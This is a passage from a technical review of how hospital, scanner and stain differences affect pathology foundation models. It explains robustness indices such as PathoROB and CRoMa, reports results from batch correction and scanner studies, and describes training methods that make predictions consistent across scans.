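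Larger models trained on more varied data did best, along with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in PathoROB. A correlation of this size allows many exceptions. In the later comparison by Grisi and colleagues, the vision-language model CONCH, trained on 21,400 slides, came joint first on Camelyon, while Hibou-L, trained on more than a million, came last. MUSK, another vision-language model, ranked only in the middle.

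### Two versions of the robustness index

The PathoROB index has the same name as the 2025 ratio but a different formula and scale. It ignores neighbours that share both the class and the hospital of the tile in question, because their closeness could be due to either. It also ignores neighbours that share neither. This leaves two informative kinds:

- SO: same class, other hospital
- OS: other class, same hospital

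The index is SO / (SO + OS), with both counts summed over all tiles. It is 0 if every informative neighbour comes from the same hospital and 1 if every one has the same class.

Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has ten nearest neighbours, and two encoders arrange them slightly differently:

| | Encoder P | Encoder Q |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 6 | 6 |
| Tumour, hospital B (SO) | 1 | 2 |
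| Normal, hospital A (OS) | 2 | 1 |
| Normal, hospital B | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 ratio | 7/8 = 0.88 | 8/7 = 1.14 |
| PathoROB index | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

For a given set of neighbours, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the index is above 0.5. The six tumour tiles from hospital A count in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, which moves it closer to 1. If there were 46 of these tiles instead of six, encoder P's ratio would be 47/48, or 0.98, but its index would still be 0.33.

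Values from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Virchow2's 1.20 is a ratio, while the range of 0.463 to 0.877 that Ebbert and Della Corte quote for the 20 models is on the PathoROB index, which cannot exceed 1. The best models score well above the point on that index where class and hospital have equal influence.

PathoROB also chooses the number of neighbours differently. It finds the number that gives each model the most accurate nearest-neighbour classification of the tissue, then uses the median of those numbers for every model. A model's score can therefore change slightly when other models are added to the comparison.

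### Correcting embeddings after training

Retraining a foundation model is expensive, so PathoROB also tested repairs that leave the model unchanged, including stain normalisation of the tiles before encoding and batch correction of the embeddings afterwards. BIFOLD reports that such repairs substantially reduced the risk of hospital-related errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte note in their summary that even combining the two left performance drops across medical centres.

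ComBat, a widely used batch correction method from gene-activity research, shows why this is difficult. For each number in an embedding, it estimates the average and spread of the values from each hospital, then shifts and rescales them to remove the differences between hospitals. This works well if the hospitals differ only in technique, but if their patients also differ, some of the difference it removes may be biological.

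Suppose one number in the embedding is 10 for every tumour and 0 for every normal tile, and that hospitals A and B have identical equipment. If 90% of A's tiles and 10% of B's tiles are tumours, the hospital averages are 9 and 1. Subtracting them gives these values:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 10 | 1 |
| Normal, hospital A | 0 | −9 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 10 | 9 |
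| Normal, hospital B | 0 | −1 |

A tumour from A is now closer to a normal tile from B than to a tumour from B. ComBat can avoid this mistake if it also receives the diagnoses, but a new patient's diagnosis is what the model is supposed to find. If all the tumours came from one hospital, even the diagnoses would not help, because nothing in the data would separate the effect of disease from the effect of the laboratory. De Jong and colleagues had expected this difficulty, arguing that the embedding directions that represent the hospital are probably not independent of those that represent disease, since hospitals treat different patients.

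Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested ComBat on predictions for whole slides. They used six foundation models, two kinds of network for combining the tiles, and four tasks, each with slides from two centres: telling benign from malignant skin tumours, finding metastases in lymph nodes, and distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer and of lung cancer. They varied how strongly centre and diagnosis were linked in the training slides, and tested on slides where the two were unrelated. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when centre and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. If two centres supply equal numbers of slides, and 90% of one centre's slides and 10% of the other's show tumours, V is 0.8.

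Accuracy fell as the link became stronger, so the bias in tile embeddings carries over to slide-level predictions. Carretero and colleagues averaged accuracy over the whole range of V, with and without ComBat. ComBat lowered accuracy in 34 of the 48 combinations of model, network and task and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. It often helped with lymph nodes but almost always reduced accuracy for breast cancer types, where the vision-language model KEEP lost 8.5 points with the attention-based network.

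This result is less favourable than PathoROB's, but the two tests differ in several ways. Carretero and colleagues used whole slides and deliberately omitted stain normalisation. In some tasks they had only a few dozen slides of the rarer class, which makes a hospital's average hard to estimate.

The advantage of the vision-language models, CONCH and KEEP, also varied by tissue. With the attention-based network and no correction, they averaged 89% and 86% on breast cancer types, while the four models trained on images alone averaged 62% to 67%. On lymph nodes, CONCH was the best of the six and KEEP the worst, and on skin tumours Virchow2 was marginally ahead of CONCH. Training on text that names types of breast cancer may help a model recognise those types without making it robust in general.

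### A margin for every tile

Grisi and colleagues recalculated the PathoROB index for 20 encoders and found that on Camelyon it uses only a minority of the data. Their Camelyon set has 20,400 tiles from two hospitals, and the rule for choosing the number of neighbours gave 11. Most of a tile's 11 nearest neighbours share both its class and its hospital, so they don't count. Depending on the encoder, only 10% to 46% of tiles had an informative neighbour among the 11. The nearest informative neighbour typically ranked about 149th.

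The index therefore compares encoders on different subsets of tiles. UNI's score, for example, comes from 9.6% of the tiles and CONCHv1.5's from 46.3%. The problem is much smaller on the other two datasets that Grisi and colleagues examined, where the neighbourhoods are larger (71 and 61 tiles). The index uses 99% to 100% of the TCGA tiles and 67% to 100% of the oesophageal ones.

The index also counts neighbours without regard to their distance. Grisi and colleagues first tried weighting each neighbour by distance, but this hardly changed the ranking of the models. They then replaced the fixed neighbourhood with a measure called the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa. For each tile, it searches outward until it has found the five nearest tiles of the same class from another hospital and the five nearest of another class from the same hospital. If the mean distances to these two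 groups are d(SO) and d(OS), the margin is:

CRoMa = [d(OS) − d(SO)] / [d(OS) + d(SO)]

The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when a tile is closer on average to the same-class tiles than to the same-hospital tiles. If those mean distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged, so spreading embeddings more widely does not raise it. Each tile has its own margin, so the results show how many tiles are vulnerable as well as how the typical tile behaves.

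On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 pathology encoders and negative for the other seven. But every encoder had some tiles for which the hospital dominated, since the mean margin of its worst tenth of tiles was negative on all three datasets. The share of Camelyon tiles without a positive margin ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

Accuracy on the tissue itself reveals little of this. The table shows nearest-neighbour accuracy for telling tumour from normal tissue and for telling the two hospitals apart, both averaged over the classes, together with the margins:

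| Encoder | Tissue accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Median CRoMa | Tiles without a positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 23% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 35% |

CONCH and Hibou-L identify tumours equally well. For a typical tile in CONCH's embeddings, the nearest tiles of the other class from the same hospital are 1.5 times as far away as the nearest tiles of the same class from the other hospital. In Hibou-L's embeddings, the same-class tiles from the other hospital are about 2.6 times as far away as the other-class tiles from the same hospital. A benchmark that mixes both hospitals in its training and test data would show no difference between the two encoders.

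DINOv2-B, which was never trained on pathology slides, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders and was slightly worse than all of them at identifying the hospital. So pathology pretraining can strengthen a hospital's signature, much as KimiaNet recognised institutions better than the network trained on photographs did. DINOv2-B is still not the better choice, because it classifies tissue less accurately, and a high margin is useful only in an encoder that also captures the biology. On the TCGA tiles, it distinguished four cancer types with 61% accuracy, lower than every pathology encoder, and its median margin was only 0.01.

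The choice of biological label also affects the margins. Grisi and colleagues tested four models that produce a single embedding for a whole slide, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. When the biopsies were labelled benign or cancerous, only one model, PRISM, had a positive median margin. On a larger set of 3,000 biopsies with six grade groups, all four medians were negative. The two sets differ in composition, so the finer labels may not be the only cause, but a hospital's signature can easily obscure subtle differences between grades.

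### How well the scores predict losses

An index of neighbouring embeddings matters in practice only if it predicts how a classifier built on them will behave. Grisi and colleagues tested this with PathoROB's own procedure, training linear probes on the embeddings while gradually increasing the link between hospital and class from a V of 0 to 1. They kept the number of tiles and the overall proportions fixed. They then tested the probes on balanced data from both the training hospitals and new ones.

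PathoROB's average performance drop expresses the loss as a share of the original accuracy, which can hide serious failures. In a two-class task, a fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% both count as a loss of about 17%, although the first leaves the model no better than chance. Grisi and colleagues instead divided the loss by the original model's accuracy above chance, which gives losses of 100% and 35%.

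They then compared the ranking of the 20 encoders by robustness with their ranking by loss. A rank correlation of 1 means that the more robust encoders always lost less:

| Dataset | CRoMa, known hospitals | PathoROB index, known hospitals | CRoMa, new hospitals | PathoROB index, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| TCGA | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Oesophagus | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

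Both measures predict these losses well at known hospitals and less well at new ones, where unfamiliar images cause additional errors. CRoMa has no consistent advantage over the older index. On Camelyon, a still simpler measure, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at recognising the hospital, would rank the encoders in almost the same order. Its rank correlation was −0.94 with the median CRoMa and −0.95 with the index. CRoMa is therefore mainly useful for finding vulnerable tiles within a dataset. Grisi and colleagues have not yet shown that developers can use it to diagnose a single model's failures.

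These losses come from shortcuts that the researchers built into the training data. A model can also fail on new slides for other reasons, as an experiment by Ebbert and Della Corte suggests. They used tiles from nine prostate biopsies, all from one hospital, to classify tissue as benign or as one of the growth patterns that determine a cancer's grade. Of the seven encoders tested, Virchow2 had the smallest share of nearest neighbours from the same slide, so its embeddings seemed the least tied to individual slides. Yet when the classifier was tested on a slide absent from its training data, Virchow2's accuracy was 47%, tied with Phikon-v2 for the lowest. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy at 60%, even though its embeddings made the slide of origin easiest to identify. Nine slides are too few for a firm ranking, but an encoder evidently needs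 to capture the relevant biology as well as exclude irrelevant signals.

### Scores of newer models

Developers now report PathoROB scores alongside accuracy. Two models from 2026 have higher average scores than any of the 20 in the original study. *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 million slides, the largest collection used for a pathology model until then. The slides came from two German university hospitals and the Mayo Clinic in the United States. *GenBio-PathFM* describes a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained only on public data, about 177,000 slides according to Grisi and colleagues.

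The table takes its PathoROB indices from Alber and colleagues for Atlas 2 and from Filiot and colleagues for the other models. The two groups reported nearly identical figures for the models they both tested.

| Model | Slides in pretraining | Camelyon | TCGA | Oesophagus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 2 | 5.5 million | 0.940 | 0.879 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 0.862 | 0.838 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
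| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

Most of the differences between models come from Camelyon, the dataset with the fewest tiles in the index. On the oesophageal tiles, the top five models score within about 0.04 of each other.

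The developers of Atlas 2 tested their own model, and five of them also co-wrote PathoROB. They used the benchmark's public code and default settings, which limited how much they could favour the model. Grisi and colleagues examined 20 encoders but not Atlas 2, so their study does not show how many of its tiles remain vulnerable.

In that independent comparison, no other encoder matched or beat GenBio-PathFM on both the median margin and the margin of the worst tenth of tiles in any of the three datasets. Its developers selected training images for variety of tissue and combined two training methods. In one, called JEPA, the network predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image instead of their pixels. Leaving out pixel-level detail might help the model ignore the stain, but Grisi and colleagues caution that it also differs from its rivals in size and data. Its data alone probably don't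 explain the result, since some came from HistAI, which also supplied the slides for Hibou-L.

Some of the training data may also overlap with the benchmark, since GenBio-PathFM and Midnight-12k were trained partly or entirely on TCGA, which supplies some of PathoROB's tiles. Midnight-12k had the highest median margin on the TCGA and oesophageal tiles but ranked seventh on Camelyon. To test whether overlap mattered, Grisi and colleagues compared oesophageal tiles from TCGA with those from other sources. Midnight-12k led on both, but by more on the TCGA tiles. Phikon, which was also trained only on TCGA, showed no comparable gain. Overlap therefore seems to exaggerate Midnight-12k's lead without fully explaining it.

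Further training can also improve existing models. Filiot and colleagues used it to raise the mean index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. As more developers use PathoROB to tune their models, however, high scores on it will become weaker evidence of robustness elsewhere. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, for instance, used the index to choose which version of each model to keep.

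The hospital label covers fixation, staining and scanning together, so these scores cannot be used to determine which of them leaves the signature. In Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon, tiles from the three of the five hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while tiles from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters. This suggests that the scanner is a major cause, but the hospitals also prepared their own slides, so confirming it requires scanning the same slides on different machines.

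## The same tissue on different scanners

When one glass slide is digitised on several scanners, the patient, section, stain and correct diagnosis stay the same, so any change in a model's output must come from the scanning.

Scanners differ at every stage of imaging, from the light source to the saved file. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, note that the optics affect sharpness, the light source affects contrast, and each manufacturer's software processes and compresses images in its own way. Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, also point to differences in the sensor and in the quantiser, which converts the sensor's signal into whole numbers. They warn that a scanner can change over time as parts wear out or its software is updated. A model tuned to a hospital's own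 scanner may then start to behave differently.

### Fourteen models on five scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast tumour slides on five machines, producing 1,920 images. Each slide came from a different patient at one Stockholm hospital. Two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model served as a control, since a sound measure of scanner effects should show little difference between them. The others were a Philips scanner and two Grundium models, one of which magnifies only 20×. The researchers resampled all the images to the same scale before cutting them into tiles.

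The study compared 13 pathology models and a ResNet, an older type of network, trained on everyday photographs. It averaged the tile embeddings for each slide, then looked for the most similar average among the 384 slides from another scanner. If the scanner had no effect on the embeddings, the closest match would always be the same slide. Between the Philips and the 20× Grundium, the match was correct for 81.8% of slides with CONCHv1.5 and only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Between the two Hamamatsu machines, it was almost always correct for every model. Virchow's embeddings still formed slightly separate groups for these two machines, so some models' embeddings may reflect differences between individual machines of the same type.

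Thiringer and colleagues also measured the distance between embeddings of the same slide from different scanners. The ResNet had the smallest distances, but only because it placed all slides close together, and it was among the worst at finding the right slide. A small distance between two scans of the same slide is therefore good only if different patients remain distinguishable.

Larger and newer models were not reliably more stable. UNI2-h, trained on more than three times as many slides as UNI, did not consistently outperform it. H-Optimus-1 was not clearly better than H-Optimus-0, and Virchow2 was at least as sensitive to the scanner as Virchow. CTransPath, a much smaller model from 2022, did better than the UNI and H-Optimus models on several measures. H0-mini, a small network trained to reproduce H-Optimus-0's outputs and to resist technical variation, was more stable than H-Optimus-0.

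The vision-language models CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were the most stable overall. Thiringer and colleagues think the most likely reason is the variety of the models' training images, but they cannot separate its effect from that of the text paired with those images. Neither model was among the most accurate on diagnostic tasks.

Virchow2's poor result is surprising, given its high score on PathoROB. This is probably because the two tests require different distinctions. PathoROB compares the influence of the hospital with that of broad tissue classes, such as tumour and normal. Finding one breast tumour among 384 depends on much finer differences, which a smaller scanner effect can obscure.

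The researchers then trained attention networks on breast cancer slides from TCGA to predict tumour grade and the status of three receptors that guide treatment. They applied these networks to the images from all five scanners. The AUC was mostly similar across scanners, but most models were consistently worse at predicting grade on images from the 20× Grundium.

Decisions about individual patients were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement between scanners with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 predicting HER2 status to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 predicting oestrogen receptor status. High agreement doesn't guarantee useful predictions. Only 8.8% of the tumours were HER2-positive, and the ResNet's HER2 predictions agreed fairly well across scanners despite a low AUC, probably because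 most of them were negative.

For most pairs of scanners, the predicted probabilities were also systematically higher for one scanner's images than for the other's. The patients and their diagnoses were identical, so two sets of probabilities with different averages cannot both be calibrated. H0-mini had this problem too, despite its relatively stable embeddings.

### How a constant AUC can hide missed cases

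Suppose a model scores 20 slides, half of which show disease, and every score is 0.20 lower on scanner B than on scanner A. The hospital treats any score above 0.50 as positive.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of diseased slides | 0.96, 0.91, 0.86, 0.81, 0.76, 0.68, 0.64, 0.59, 0.54, 0.42 | 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.61, 0.56, 0.48, 0.44, 0.39, 0.34, 0.22 |
| Scores of healthy slides | 0.62, 0.57, 0.46, 0.41, 0.37, 0.33, 0.30, 0.27, 0.24, 0.21 | 0.42, 0.37, 0.26, 0.21, 0.17, 0.13, 0.10, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 |
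| AUC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 100% |
| Mean predicted probability | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The model ranks the slides in the same order on both scanners, so the AUC is the same. But on scanner B it misses five of the ten diseased slides instead of one. Its average predicted probability of disease there is 35%, although half the slides show disease.

Lowering the threshold for scanner B to 0.30 would restore the original sensitivity and specificity. To find the right threshold, the hospital needs either slides scanned on both machines or enough diagnosed cases from the new one. Changing the threshold works only if the slides keep the same ranking on the new scanner, which was not the case for benign and atypical breast slides in Granada.

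The way these models compute scores can produce a nearly uniform shift. Filiot and colleagues plotted H-Optimus-0's embeddings of the same tissue from several scanners and found clouds of points with similar shapes in different positions. Suppose a scanner adds the same vector v to every tile embedding. The attention weights add up to 1, so if they don't change, the slide's average embedding moves from z to z + v. If the final layer computes the score as w·z + b, every slide's score changes by w·v, and the order of the slides stays the same. Converting the scores to probabilities preserves this order, but the probabilities don't all change by the same amount.

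In practice the shift is only roughly uniform, and the attention weights can also change. Thiringer and colleagues found that the change in probabilities depended on both the model and the pair of scanners, so a single correction would not work for every installation.

### A British section and a Norwegian section

Henriksen and colleagues studied scanner effects on a larger scale, using 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients and eight foundation models. Their main task was to predict survival after surgery for colorectal cancer. They trained attention networks on 1,138 patients whose slides had gone through two scanners, tuned them on 1,112 others, and tested them on 2,856 patients from a British clinical trial.

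The test used two sections of the same tumour. A British laboratory cut, stained and scanned one section, 4 µm thick. A laboratory in Oslo stained the other, 5 µm thick, and scanned it on five scanners. The training images came from two of these scanners, and images from the other three had been used only for tuning.

Differences between the five Norwegian scans come from the scanners alone. Differences between the British scan and a Norwegian one could come from the scanner, the section's thickness or stain, or slight differences in the tissue itself. Scanning the British section on a Norwegian machine would have separated the effects of preparation from those of scanning, but the design did not include this. The summary results pool each patient's scans, so they don't show how much of the disagreement each cause produced. The number of patients with both sections is also uncertain, because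 the paper gives both 2,875 and 1,050.

In a separate experiment, Henriksen and colleagues trained a linear probe on one group of patients to identify which of the five Norwegian scanners had produced a tile, then tested it on the trial patients. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The probe was right for 98.6% of tiles with Hibou-L, 99.2% with Prov-GigaPath and more than 99.8% with the other six models. All five scanners had scanned the same Norwegian slides, so neither biology nor staining can explain this accuracy.

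Predictions were not necessarily less stable when the scanner was easier to identify from a model's embeddings. The scanner was hardest to identify from Hibou-L's embeddings, but survival predictions based on them varied the most between scans.

The researchers measured this variation with an inconsistency score:

inconsistency = (average standard deviation of one patient's scores across scans) / (standard deviation of scores across all patients and scanners)

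They took the denominator from the tuning patients. A value of 0.5 means a patient's score typically varies between scans half as much as scores vary overall. Dividing by the overall spread prevents a model from appearing consistent merely because all its scores are close together. They also measured classification agreement, the share of patients who receive the same prediction of a good or poor outcome from two different scans.

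With ordinary training, inconsistency in the survival task ranged from 0.31 for H-Optimus-1 to 0.65 for Hibou-L. Agreement was 91% for both H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2 but only 75% for Hibou-L, meaning that two scans of the same tumour led to opposite predictions for about a quarter of patients. These values come from the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives more favourable ones, such as an inconsistency of 0.52 and an agreement of about 80% for Hibou-L, without explaining the difference.

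### Penalising disagreement between scans

Henriksen and colleagues reduced this inconsistency without changing the foundation models. They changed how the network on top of the foundation model is trained. Training adjusts this network to minimise a loss, a number that measures its errors, and they added two losses that penalise it for responding differently to two scans of the same slide.

The first loss applies to tiles. Software aligns the two scans so that each tile from one scanner has a partner showing the same spot on the other. The loss compares the tile with its partner and with five tiles from another patient on the tile's own scanner. If s is the cosine similarity to the partner and s₁ to s₅ are the similarities to the other patient's tiles, the loss is:

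−log [ exp(s/0.1) / (exp(s/0.1) + exp(s₁/0.1) + … + exp(s₅/0.1)) ]

When the scanner dominates the similarity scores, the partner might have a similarity of 0.6 to the first tile and the other patient's tiles 0.8, which gives a loss of 3.64. If training changes these similarities to 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.09. The other patient's tiles come from the same scanner as the first tile, so the network can reduce the loss only by relying on the tissue.

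The second loss is the average squared difference between the two scans' final scores. Henriksen and colleagues argue that it is needed because later layers can magnify a small remaining difference between embeddings if that difference helps predict the training labels. The full loss is:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (tile loss + score loss)

The weight λ sets the importance of consistency relative to correct predictions. Once trained, the network needs only one scan per patient.

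The researchers repeated the experiment on a second task, predicting whether an early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The test slides came from about 290 patients at 21 Dutch hospitals. Each slide went through the same two scanners that had supplied the training images, so this test isolates the scanner but includes no unfamiliar machine. The table shows the results without and with the added losses:

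| Foundation model | Survival: inconsistency | Survival: agreement | Lymph nodes: inconsistency | Lymph nodes: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.424 → 0.164 | 90.3% → 93.8% | 0.167 → 0.088 | 84.9% → 94.9% |
| H-Optimus-1 | 0.310 → 0.143 | 91.0% → 94.5% | 0.164 → 0.071 | 84.8% → 96.1% |
| Hibou-L | 0.648 → 0.204 | 74.9% → 92.0% | 0.210 → 0.105 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.536 → 0.229 | 82.0% → 90.7% | 0.235 → 0.100 | 80.0% → 92.6% |
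| Prov-GigaPath | 0.466 → 0.163 | 85.1% → 95.3% | 0.169 → 0.094 | 85.7% → 92.7% |
| UNI | 0.408 → 0.148 | 85.7% → 93.9% | 0.279 → 0.122 | 75.2% → 91.9% |
| UNI2-h | 0.433 → 0.161 | 90.0% → 93.4% | 0.173 → 0.076 | 84.2% → 96.0% |
| Virchow2 | 0.344 → 0.126 | 91.0% → 95.2% | 0.221 → 0.084 | 80.0% → 97.1% |

The raw values are easier to interpret than the paper's percentages. The paper reports a 217% improvement for Hibou-L in the survival task because it divides the reduction in inconsistency by the new value. Relative to the old value, inconsistency fell by 69%.

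Accuracy also rose in the lymph node task, where Virchow2's average AUC increased from 0.64 to 0.73. All eight models exceeded 0.70 with the added losses, but only Hibou-L did without them. In the survival task, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Henriksen and colleagues suggest that the losses steer the network towards biological features. In support, they found that embeddings of different patients from the same scanner became less similar, so the network had not simply learned to make all embeddings alike.

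The size of the AUC gain is less certain than its direction. The lymph node task had no separate tuning set, so λ may have been chosen using the test patients, which would make the gain look too large.

Too much weight on consistency reduces accuracy. A network that gave every patient the same score would have a score loss of zero but would be useless. Henriksen and colleagues tried 28 values of λ from 0 to 1,000, with 20 training runs for each. As λ increased, consistency and accuracy at first improved together, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell while consistency continued to improve.

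The weight that gave the best compromise varied with the model and the task. It ranged from 20 for H-Optimus-0 to 150 for Virchow2 on survival, and from 7.5 for Hibou-L to 150 for Virchow2 on lymph nodes. For Prov-GigaPath it was 125 on one task and 40 on the other, so developers probably have to tune it for each model and task.

For survival, the researchers chose the value of λ that maximised the c-index minus 0.627 times the inconsistency. The c-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the correct order of survival. Under this rule, reducing inconsistency by 0.1 is worth a loss of about 0.06 in the c-index. Another developer might reasonably prefer a smaller λ.

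### The paired scans each repair needs

Henriksen and colleagues need two scans of most of the slides used to train the diagnostic model. In the lymph node task, they used a randomly recoloured copy where a second scan was missing. They expect such copies alone to help somewhat, but less than real scans.

ScanGen, the earlier method of Carloni and colleagues, keeps the paired scans separate from the diagnostic training data. A small network first transforms the foundation model's embeddings, and a second part combines them into a prediction. The loss for the first network is:

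(1 − α) × d(same specimen, two scanners)² + α × max(0, r − d(two specimens, same scanner))²

Here d is the cosine distance, α balances the two terms, and r is the distance beyond which different specimens no longer need to be pushed apart. The paired slides don't need diagnoses, so a developer could reuse them for other tasks.

Carloni and colleagues used ScanGen to predict mutations in the EGFR gene, which guide the treatment of lung cancer. They used 1,144 public slides as diagnostic training data. The paired collection had 323 specimens, each scanned on six machines at 40× and once more at 20×. They used only 54 of these specimens to train with the ScanGen loss, 45 for tuning and 224 for testing.

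They measured instability as the standard deviation of a specimen's scores across scanners, divided by the absolute value of their mean:

| Foundation model | Scanner variation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 → 0.121 | 0.738 → 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 → 0.318 | 0.733 → 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 → 0.206 | 0.744 → 0.758 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 → 0.414 | 0.736 → 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 → 0.215 | 0.821 → 0.835 |

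Variation fell for every model, by 69% for Phikon but only 8% for Prov-GigaPath. These scores can be positive or negative, so for uncertain cases the mean may be close to zero and the ratio very large, which is a weakness of the measure. The AUC gains are also small for a test of 224 specimens.

Training on three scanner types reduced variation across all six by 27%, and the benefit of adding more types levelled off at five. The least useful combinations often included both Leica scanners, probably because their images are similar.

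Henriksen and colleagues conclude that their approach works better than ScanGen. With H-Optimus-0, their training losses reduced inconsistency in survival predictions by 61%. ScanGen reduced variation by 34% when it averaged all tiles equally, and by 11% with an attention network like the one Henriksen and colleagues used. Their additional loss on the final score may explain the difference, but the two groups also studied different cancers and used different measures.

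A third method, SLIDERULER, corrects embeddings without training a diagnostic network. Hou and Huang (2026) describe it in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*. It estimates the scanner's effect on one region of a slide from other regions of the same slide, in four steps:

1. Paired scans show in which directions scanners tend to move embeddings.
2. For a new slide, the method matches nine other regions with similar tissue from a reference scanner, ignoring those directions.
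3. The median difference between the nine regions and their matches gives an estimate of the scanner's effect.
4. A formula learned from the paired scans converts this estimate into a correction for the region of interest.

Hou and Huang tested two small encoders on 48 slides, using ten regions per slide and five scanners. The average distance between an embedding and its counterpart from the reference scanner fell by 39% for one encoder and 21% for the other. When the scanner was absent from training, the reductions were 26% and 16%.

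Most of this improvement did not depend on the individual slide, since more than 90% of it remained when the nine regions came from another slide on the same scanner. For one encoder, a simple linear correction shared by all slides reduced the distance further, by 48% when the scanner was known. On unfamiliar scanners, however, it made 20% of that encoder's embeddings noticeably worse, compared with 3% for SLIDERULER.

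Hou and Huang have not yet shown that SLIDERULER improves diagnoses on real scans. They planned to test it on prostate biopsies and set a minimum of ten patients with enough suitable tissue for training, but no more than six qualified.

| Method | Paired scans used for training | Diagnoses needed for the paired slides? |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness losses | Two scans of most diagnostic training slides, from 1,138 patients for survival | Yes |
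| ScanGen | A separate set of 54 specimens, each with seven scans | No |
| SLIDERULER | 32 slides per experiment, on up to five scanners | No |

All three methods need only one scan of a new patient's slide and leave the foundation model unchanged. The alternative is to adjust the foundation model, so that every later application benefits. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* does this by training small additions to the model's layers on public matched scans. For each of seven models, the researchers then searched 256 tiles for the one showing the same spot on another scanner. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from between 75% and 98% to more than 99% on combinations of scanner and stain absent from training, although the tissue itself had appeared in training. In a separate set of classification tasks, the average calibration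 error increased for four of the seven models, so developers need to check calibration again after aligning embeddings.

Colour differences can also be corrected without paired tissue. Ji and colleagues used a commercial slide that carries patches of known colour, scanned it on machines at four sites, and used the results to convert each scanner's colours to a common standard. On 1,161 prostate biopsy images, this consistently improved a model's calibration and significantly improved its grading of cancer. The method requires only one reference slide per site, but it cannot restore detail lost through poor focus or compression.

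## Differences in staining

One slide can be scanned on many scanners, but staining the same section with many protocols is much harder. To isolate the effect of the stain, researchers usually either stain neighbouring sections of the same tissue or recolour a digital image. But neighbouring sections contain different cells, and recolouring reproduces only the change in colour, not the other effects of staining.

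### Why the colour varies

Staining varies from day to day even within one laboratory. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* cites an experiment in which Gray and colleagues stained the same tissue repeatedly. The ratio of haematoxylin to eosin differed by 0.47% on average within a day and by 8.32% between days. In *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, the output of one staining instrument varied by 23% to 28% over five days, an easily visible difference.

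Laboratories also use different dye recipes and leave slides in the dye for different lengths of time. *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (Ochi, Komura and colleagues, 2024) lists the recipe and exposure to light as causes of colour variation. Light fades the dyes, so an archived slide may be paler than it was when new. Thicker sections look darker because they hold more dye.

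### How software separates the dyes

To adjust the two dyes independently, software first has to work out how much of each is in a pixel. It starts by converting brightness into optical density (OD):

OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

Here I is the pixel's brightness in one colour channel, and I₀ is the brightness of bare glass, usually 255. If a layer of dye lets through a tenth of the light, its optical density is 1. A second identical layer lets through a tenth of that tenth, so the total is 2. Optical densities therefore add up where dyes overlap, which brightness values do not. For a pixel that contains both dyes:

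OD = S × C

S is the stain matrix. It has one column per dye, which gives the dye's absorption of red, green and blue light. C holds the amounts of the two dyes. Typical columns are (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for haematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin. A pixel with 0.6 units of haematoxylin and 0.3 of eosin then has these values:

| Channel | Optical density | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
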